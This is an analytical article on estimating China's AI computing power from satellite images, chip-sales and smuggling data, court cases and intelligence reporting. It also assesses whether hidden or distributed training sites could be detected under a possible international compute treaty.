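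Pictures are also poor evidence of how heavily the computers are working. At Zhangbei, snow in some of the fan openings suggested that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it. But a turning fan does not show whether the chips are running at 30% or 90% of their capacity. Epoch AI says data centres on average draw 60–80% of the power they could use. A building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

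Electricity records are better evidence of use. Caixin Global quotes official statistics showing that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW. That figure covers the whole city, so an analyst would need the meter readings for the site in question. Thermal images might partly substitute for these readings, since they show where heat is escaping. The Federation of American Scientists mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

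### Training or serving users?

Even a perfect record of electricity use might not show whether a site is training models or answering users' questions, because the same chips can do both. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think power consumption would probably be a difficult way to tell the two apart if a well-resourced state were disguising its work. They suggest that inspectors might manage it with temporary access to the code, which would let them learn what each kind of work looks like on those machines.

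The network inside the building is a more promising clue. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that produce text for users. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. But someone would have to go inside to check the cables.

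The difference matters because an estimate of capacity gives only an upper limit on training. If 100,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the operator used only a fifth of them for training, the training total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶, but the site would have the same number of fans. The capacity of one site also does not limit the largest model a state can train, since several data centres may be able to work together.

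### What contracts, employees and intercepts could add

A rental contract can show who uses a site and how much of it. Anthropic's announcement about Colossus 1 gave figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's. Regulators may soon collect more information of this kind. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that rents computing power equal to more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies. Data centres that do not answer questions about their customers come under suspicion. But ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule, and the answers might not be public.

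Plans and purchase orders need more caution. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes projects that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved. The documents showed what the companies hoped to install. But American export rules barred the sale of those chips to China, so local approval was weak evidence that the companies would get them.

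An employee may know what a data centre's chips are for. TechNode (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. These people said the chips would serve users and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on them. Satellite images could not have shown the type or purpose of the chips, especially before the chips arrived.

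Pictures could still test the reported number and type of chips. Epoch AI's forecast for a future building at Horinger implies that each 950DT needs about 1.8 kW of IT power, so 160,000 would need roughly 280 MW. If the finished site had cooling for only 100 MW, either the number or the chip type would probably be wrong. Extra cooling would prove little, because DeepSeek reportedly plans to expand the site well beyond these chips. Pictures would not test the claim about purpose, and DeepSeek could change its plans once the chips were running.

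The people who schedule a data centre's work would know its purpose, but a technician who installs servers might never learn what they run. The technician could still count the servers and read their labels. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, but they are discussing international agreements in which the monitored states cooperate to some extent.

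Intercepted messages between engineers could be equally revealing. People running a long training job have to report failures and, like the German radar crews who tracked flying bombs, need those reports to be accurate. They would normally encrypt the messages, but an eavesdropper might still measure how much data passes between sites. A heavy, steady flow between two data centres could mean that both are being used to train one model, or that files are being copied from one to the other. A lack of such traffic would be only weak evidence against training, because a large data centre can be used to train a model without exchanging much data with the outside world.

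## How much AI computing power China has

The Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab data centres together hold chips equal to about 236,000 Nvidia H100s. Nobody outside China has a full list of the country's other sites, so analysts who want a national total add up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented. They cannot use serial numbers, the way the Allies did to estimate German tank production, because they have no random sample of captured chips.

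### Adding up the chips

The most complete public attempt is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The table sets its parts beside a slightly later estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026):

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
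| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| ChinaTalk's total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's legal chip purchases are the most reliable figure, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nvidia also designed several weaker chips for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, so analysts know where those chips went.

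The legal purchases come to almost 2 million chips, but only 460,000 H100-equivalents. About 1.5 million of them were H20s, each of which counts as 0.15 of an H100 because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 has so much fast memory that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running models to answer users' questions. The 460,000 figure therefore understates China's capacity to serve users.

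Remote use of chips abroad is the largest and least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the result to allow for projects nobody has found. It doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. This argument is not very convincing, since chips in a Malaysian data centre exchange most of their data with one another. However, a foreign government could cut off access to these chips, which it could not do to chips inside China. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million.

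The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate, also about 2.8 million, based on how much computing China's AI companies seem to need. The two analysts had not shared their numbers, but the second said his method involved much more "vibes-based guessing" and that both might be wrong in ways that cancelled out. Two estimates this uncertain would normally differ by several hundred thousand even if both methods were sound. The near-perfect match was probably luck, so it does not justify a narrower range.

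### Which chips have no known owner

Another way to estimate China's share is to start with world production and assign chips to owners. Epoch AI estimates sales from company earnings, analysts' research and press reports, then uses similar sources to work out who bought the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to a company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. The paper calls these "chips", but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's world figure in that unit.

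Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It leaves out Chinese makers such as Alibaba and Cambricon, whose chips add about 200,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million, close to Epoch AI's total, but this is not independent confirmation because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI.

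Smuggled chips are probably counted in the other categories. If a Malaysian company buys servers and secretly sends them to Shenzhen, sales records will still show a Malaysian owner. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

The newest figures come from customs records, which indicated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted individual machines, put China at 15% of the performance in its dataset and the United States at 75%. Such datasets depend on what owners disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China, also from Epoch AI, as a lower bound.

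### Chips made in China

In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in the past year as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total of 1.31 million. ChinaTalk counted 1.25 million. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 805,000 chips from 2025 equal about 550,000 Nvidia H100s.

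The number of chips is more certain than their performance. ChinaTalk points out that nobody has independently tested Huawei's large systems the way analysts test Nvidia's. If the chips reached only 70% of the expected speed, the domestic total would fall by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, even if the count were correct.

Memory limits how fast Huawei can grow. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and American rules restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

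A change in American policy could matter far more. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a newer chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, to selected Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's estimate left out the pending orders. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a scenario in which the United States exported three million H200s in 2026. Those chips alone would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk estimated China had bought, made, smuggled and rented in total.

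### Estimating what smugglers carried

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for doubtful allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

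The export estimate depends mostly on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If, for example, 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and made up a quarter of the smuggled total, which is Epoch AI's central guess, that total would be 600,000. It would be under 190,000 if they made up 80%, and 1.5 million if they made up 10%. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to a trade that crosses several borders.

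The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The methods are not fully independent, since five cases appear on both lists, and some servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may be the ones in an American indictment. Epoch AI averaged the results, which gave a narrower range than either method had, though part of that apparent precision comes from the averaging.

The published estimates also rely on one another. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's model for the dealers. All three drew on many of the same newspaper investigations, so their broad agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inquiries would be. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. News of one indictment raised ChinaTalk's median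 for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips.

Customs records offer a check that does not depend on dealers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to lie to Chinese customs, while exporters have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs. However, countries classify goods and record their origin differently, and the records do not identify the chips inside the servers.

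### What the court cases establish

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has ruled on the central allegation in either.

The larger case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say the receiving company had no room for so many servers, which suggests that they went elsewhere but doesn't show how many reached China.

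The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse or with a legitimate buyer, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

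The American government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed on 16 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. Investigators inspected the company in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

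Guilty pleas are better evidence, but they involve fewer chips. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to Lokmat Times' *US busts China-linked AI chip smuggling ring worth $50 million* (2025). At prices from other cases on Epoch AI's list, that sum would buy roughly 4,300 to 6,400 chips, but the plea deal indicates that 1,776 reached China. Estimates based on the dollar figures in press releases may therefore overstate how many chips arrived.

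Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that the network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Krupp had likewise filed its name off its tanks' nameplates.

Purchase records can show that restricted chips reached particular users. The Washington non-profit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. These records are more specific than the large estimates, but they cover a tiny part of the trade.

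Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reports that he thought servers weighing nearly two tons would be easy to track, and that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, contradicted him. An Nvidia spokesman had told The New York Times in 2024 that the company could not track products after selling them, according to Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. If so, Nvidia's lack of evidence did little to show whether smuggling was happening. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and says it found no sign of diversion there. But inspectors at a data centre can discover missing chips only by comparing those present with the import records.

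### The reported campaign by China's spy agency

In late November 2026 The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had been running a secret campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips. Buckley and Barnes write in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team that reports directly to him. The team allegedly helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips, and gathers intelligence on the industry. The sources are anonymous serving and former security officials from the United States, Europe and other Asian countries.

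Their access is hard to judge. Some had been briefed on the campaign, so they may have known only what a colleague had written in a summary. None appears to have worked inside the ministry. The underlying information could have come from an agent, an intercepted message or another government, which deserve different degrees of trust.

The officials may also have had motives for talking. Washington was about to tighten its rules on overseas data centres, and the Treasury Secretary was publicly accusing the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. A leak about Chinese spies would help anyone who wanted stricter controls. This is a reason for caution, though officials may want stricter controls because the reports are true.

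If an American agency had shared one agent's account with its allies, agreement among several officials from three continents would be circular reporting, even though the officials look like independent sources.

Chen's articles provide some independent support. In April he told his officers to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to solve the problem of technologies that China could not get by asking or buying. He was writing for Communist Party readers and had no reason to help the American case. The articles confirm that foreign technology controls were a priority for the ministry, but they do not confirm that it smuggled chips.

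A reader who does not know the officials' names cannot judge their reliability and would have to grade them F on the Admiralty scale. The claim that the ministry has a chip campaign deserves a 2, probably true. The claim that it helps smugglers deserves a 3, since it fits the ministry's known behaviour but lacks public confirmation. The reporters know who the officials are and could reasonably give them a better letter grade.

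American officials have separately claimed that Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, worked with the ministry to spy on Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China called that claim "pure fabrication", but its reply did not address the wider campaign. Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that it did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips* describes another Times report, which linked companies around her family to Chinese military suppliers but did not establish that the armed forces had used the computing power.

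Buckley and Barnes describe no intercepted messages, and neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk used any in their estimates. ChinaTalk hopes the American government has a better secret estimate. Reports of the campaign don't include a number of chips, but they affect the guess about undetected smuggling. If a spy agency is helping the smugglers, investigators may be catching a smaller share of them than of tax evaders.

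### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how easily people confuse different counts. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from December 2024, states that the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all 2,048 chips. The report's cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

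In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. This is compatible with DeepSeek's claim that it used 2,048 chips for one training run, since the others could have been serving users or running experiments, but many people took the estimate as proof that DeepSeek had lied. SemiAnalysis thought that about 10,000 of the chips were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the whole stock would have the computing power of about 24,500 H100s.

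A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export rules. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true if Nvidia meant the chips that trained a particular model and the official meant all the chips DeepSeek could use. DeepSeek could also have rented H100s abroad without smuggling any. The official was anonymous and offered no documents, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in showing that its chips had not been diverted illegally.

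The argument resumed when DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers the long initial run, in which a model learns from trillions of words or parts of words, and several later stages that need less computing. Huawei did not specify which stage had used its chips. If DeepSeek used them only for the later stages, it could still have relied on Nvidia chips for most of the computing.

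### Announced data centres and working ones

Counts of Chinese data centres often mix planned sites with working ones. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, identified 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 were outside China. The researchers searched for sites that Chinese sources called "intelligence computing centres" or supercomputing centres, or described as used for AI. A local government that needs to justify a subsidy may apply these descriptions loosely.

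The report found a combined capacity of more than 750 exaflops at 184 of these centres. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) It concluded that China would exceed its 2025 target of 105 exaflops for AI. But the 750 exaflops included unfinished sites. The total and the target may also use different units, since a chip can do many more operations a second with less precise numbers. Chinese officials reported 246 exaflops for all kinds of computing in June 2024. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 exaflops of 16-bit operations for AI alone, given at a Chinese industry conference a year later. Some of that increase probably came from a change in what officials were measuring.

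An H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, so one exaflop at 16 bits takes roughly 1,000 H100s. If Strider and SCSP's figures use that measure, their average centre would have about 4,100 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. A few large sites can have more computing power than dozens of small ones, so the number of centres is a poor measure of total capacity.

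A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech, which gave the country's AI computing power as 1,590 exaflops by the end of 2025. If measured at 16-bit precision, this would equal about 1.6 million H100s, a little below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The comparison is useful because Chinese officials could count machines that foreign analysts cannot see. But the official figure had doubled in six months and was about 50% above a forecast by the research firm IDC. The government may have included chips that companies had ordered but not switched on.

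Satellite pictures of individual sites can show which planned buildings have been built, but so far only for a small part of the national total. The three Chinese sites at the start of this section hold about 13% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is inside the country. According to Epoch AI, one report suggests that the Horinger campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. Satellite pictures from 18 August 2026 showed that construction had not yet started on one of the buildings planned for the first phase.

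## Whether a hidden AI data centre could be found

Analysts can measure a data centre from outside once they know where it is. A government that wanted to train AI in secret, perhaps in breach of a treaty, would try to hide the site, as Iran tried to hide its enrichment plant at Fordow. So far no treaty limits AI training, and no secret data centre has been exposed, so researchers cannot test their methods on a real case. Their estimates of what an agency could find are therefore much less certain than historians' accounts of the search for Soviet reactors.

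### Where intelligence fits in the proposed agreements

Most of this research concerns a possible treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure that known chips are used within the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody is hiding chips already made. Intelligence gathering matters most for finding hidden chips.

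Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, including agents and intercepts. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because states could probably get round the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. But they say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be, and that its findings are harder for third parties to check.

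The layers that depend on people are less independent of each other than they appear from the list, because a state that frightens its engineers into silence makes whistleblowing, honest interviews and the recruitment of agents all less likely. This would affect intercepts less, though frightened people also say less on the telephone.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be useful, but they would rely mainly on tracking chips. They argue that secret sites may be hard to find and that several can train a model together, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips could also show roughly where they are by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must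 be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere.

Tracking cannot account for chips that disappeared before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as sites get smaller. If every new chip went to a monitored site, agencies would have to search only once, when the agreement started. But that search would be large, because it would have to include the chips already smuggled into China.

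### How small a site can satellites find?

In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in the sample with a capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). They assume 10 MW is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips.

They do not say how many large sites the sample contained. If there were only 10, a program that finds three-quarters of such sites would still find all 10 about one time in 18. If there were 100, finding them all would be good evidence that the program finds at least 97% of such sites. The four misses are also weak evidence by themselves, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single study,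 and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the owners of the data centres in the sample presumably had not tried to hide them.

There is also a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere near 10 MW. Satellite analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, and smaller sites use equipment that is common on other buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | How unusual it looks |
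|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a shipping container, and one with 10,000 can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

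Because the limit depends on heat, it is really a limit in megawatts, and more computing power will fit under it as chips improve.

Whether a site of 10,000 H100s matters depends on what the treaty forbids. In 90 days at 40% of top speed, the chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-5. Proposed caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The site would pass the lowest cap in a day and a half but would need four years to reach the highest. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips. That many chips would need less than 3 MW of IT power, well below the size that Clymer's program could find.

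A state that wanted to hide a large site could build it underground, make it look like an ordinary factory or generate its own electricity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, states that the largest data centres cannot be hidden because they use too much power and land. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. Perhaps a million chips have no known owner, but that number sets only a loose upper limit on how many could be in a hidden site.

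### Following up false alarms

A search program also has to avoid flagging too many ordinary buildings. Suppose one of 30,000 candidate buildings hides a data centre, and a program always flags it but also flags 1% of the others. Analysts would have about 300 false leads and one true one. If they could rule out 99% of the false leads with electricity records, about three would remain, few enough to examine closely.

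Both numbers in this example are guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for Clymer's program, and a rate measured in one country might not apply to another. The figure of 30,000 is the top of a published estimate of how many data centres in the world use more than 0.1 MW. A satellite search would also have to consider factories, warehouses and hospitals. If that brought the total to a million buildings, the same error rate would produce 10,000 false leads. A search for sites above 10 MW in a single country would produce far fewer.

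The electricity records would probably clear fewer than 99% of the leads. A data centre draws a heavy load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A cold store that the program wrongly flagged because of its cooling equipment might also have an electricity bill like a data centre's, so both tests would sometimes flag the same wrong building. The local utility would also have to share its records, which a state hiding a site would be unlikely to allow.

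A tip from a person could help more than a better program. If a reliable source placed the site in a district with 30 possible buildings, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce no false leads about three times in four. The CIA used a tailor's account in this way when it chose a U-2 target near Tomsk. Once analysts had a suspect building, they could use sensors to pick up vibration from its cooling equipment, even if the equipment is underground. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country. The operator could also damp the vibration.

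### What intercepts can reach

A hidden data centre is probably most exposed to eavesdroppers before it opens, because somebody has to order chips and transformers, hire builders, arrange a power supply and persuade engineers to move. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that agencies could look for such activity in communications and in financial records of chip rentals and hiring. The Bitterfeld calcium shipments are a good precedent, because Soviet officials could disguise the customer's name but still had to tell the railway where to send the wagons.

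Agencies can also track shipments, as American authorities secretly did to see whether AI hardware ended up in China, according to Nusca (2025). Some buyers reveal their plans in permit documents, as in the Chinese projects that Tom's Hardware described. A state hiding a data centre would keep such documents out of public files, but its officials would still need to write them.

The staff may be easier to track than the equipment. Scher estimates that probably tens of thousands of people could advance the most capable AI. An agency might notice if several of them stopped publishing or moved to the same remote town, much as British analysts once located a group of German biophysicists from their letters home. This method will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, which Scher thinks may happen.

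Once the site is running, intercepts can reveal much less. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy traffic between chips stays on cables inside the site. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as new training data, software updates or copies of the model. An operator could disconnect the training network from the outside, and an eavesdropper would then need an agent or a hidden device inside the building.

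Even good intercepts about construction may not show what the site is for, since the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A secret customer makes the innocent explanation less likely, but a military computing centre might be secret for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

### Would somebody talk?

Suppose 500 people work at a hidden site, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of reporting it to a foreign government or an inspectorate. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 stay silent for a year is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one report is therefore 63% within a year and 95% within three years.

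These inputs are also guesses. Nobody has published a typical staff size for a secret AI data centre, and many of the staff might not know its purpose, as was the case at Vector, a Soviet virus institute. If only 30 people at the data centre knew enough to report it, the chance of a report would be 6% within one year and 16% within three.

The 0.2% figure is even less certain, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it could be far too high for a repressive state. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. If 500 people had known about the programme and each had a 0.2% chance per year of revealing it, the odds against 14 years of silence would have been more than a million to one.

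The result is also too optimistic because it assumes that people decide independently. Engineers at one site face the same guards, travel restrictions and threats to their families. Suppose there is a 50% chance that security prevents anyone from reporting, and that otherwise the original figures apply. The chance of a report within three years then falls from 95% to about 48%, and it cannot exceed 50% however long the site operates.

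Money can make people more willing to talk. Scher's proposal is modelled on the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. The US Senate has passed a bill to create a similar programme for chip smuggling. But these rewards come from enforceable fines, and no court can fine a foreign government for a secret data centre. An engineer at such a site would also need a safe way to make contact and probably a way out of the country. Scher also proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers' families.

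Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. States are also difficult targets for spies. Mulligan warns that counter-intelligence services may use AI to predict where case officers will meet their agents, much as researchers have tried to predict crime.

Rewards would also attract people who invent information, so analysts would need reports they could check. If an informant names a building and describes its power supply, analysts can compare the report with satellite images of the site.

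### Training spread over many sites

A state might avoid building a large site by spreading the training across several smaller ones. Researchers at Google and elsewhere have developed methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then combine their changes, send the result back to every site and repeat the process. This requires far less data exchange than having all the chips compare results after every step, so the sites can be far apart and use ordinary internet connections.

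Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated how far a developer could get by spreading the work across small sites. The institute's researchers have proposed a treaty that would require the registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the strictest such rule yet suggested. In the simulation, a developer with enough money could exceed the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations, and even 10²⁶, using only sites below that size. Spreading the work out wasted computing power, and at 10²⁵ operations, with sites connected at typical household internet speeds, it cost about three times as much as using a single site.

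The real experiments are much smaller. The largest published training run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the estimate for GPT-5. Most of the simulation's efficiency figures come from tests with at most 16 copies of a model, but some simulated projects use thousands of sites. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations. The simulation assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to run the project for up to two years.

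If Rahman is right, a lack of heavy traffic between data centres is poor evidence that they are not working together. The messages could be encrypted and look much like household internet use. Rahman rates the main countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips that can verify their location | High | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
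| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Spreading out also creates risks for the developer. The project needs more chips, and more people to buy, install and repair them. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 63%. But the people at one small site may not know about the others, and a few chips in an office are not proof of a forbidden training run. Some newer training methods can also continue after losing a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously.

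### Plan A and the chips that nobody finds

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to jointly control the pace of AI development and let each other's auditors into their data centres. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in enormous data centres, and the governments would trace the rest through chipmakers' customer records.

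The plan assumes that a cheating government would use the remaining 1.5% to develop the most dangerous military AI it could. The group calculates that the cheater would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, because its secret project would have far less computing power than everybody else. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

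The estimate of 98.5% looks optimistic. Epoch AI's central figure for smuggling into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. That is twice the 1.5% that would be missed under Plan A's estimate. American and Chinese officials might trace many of the smuggled chips if they pooled their records, but a government that planned to cheat would have no reason to hand over the useful records.

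A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, three times the number in the scenario, and worries that this would be enough to run very many AI systems as capable as people if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the human brain. Another participant replied that a secret project would pick up new ideas from outside but not computing power. On that view, the two countries should let AI improve mainly through more chips, which a secret project could not match, and hold back better algorithms.

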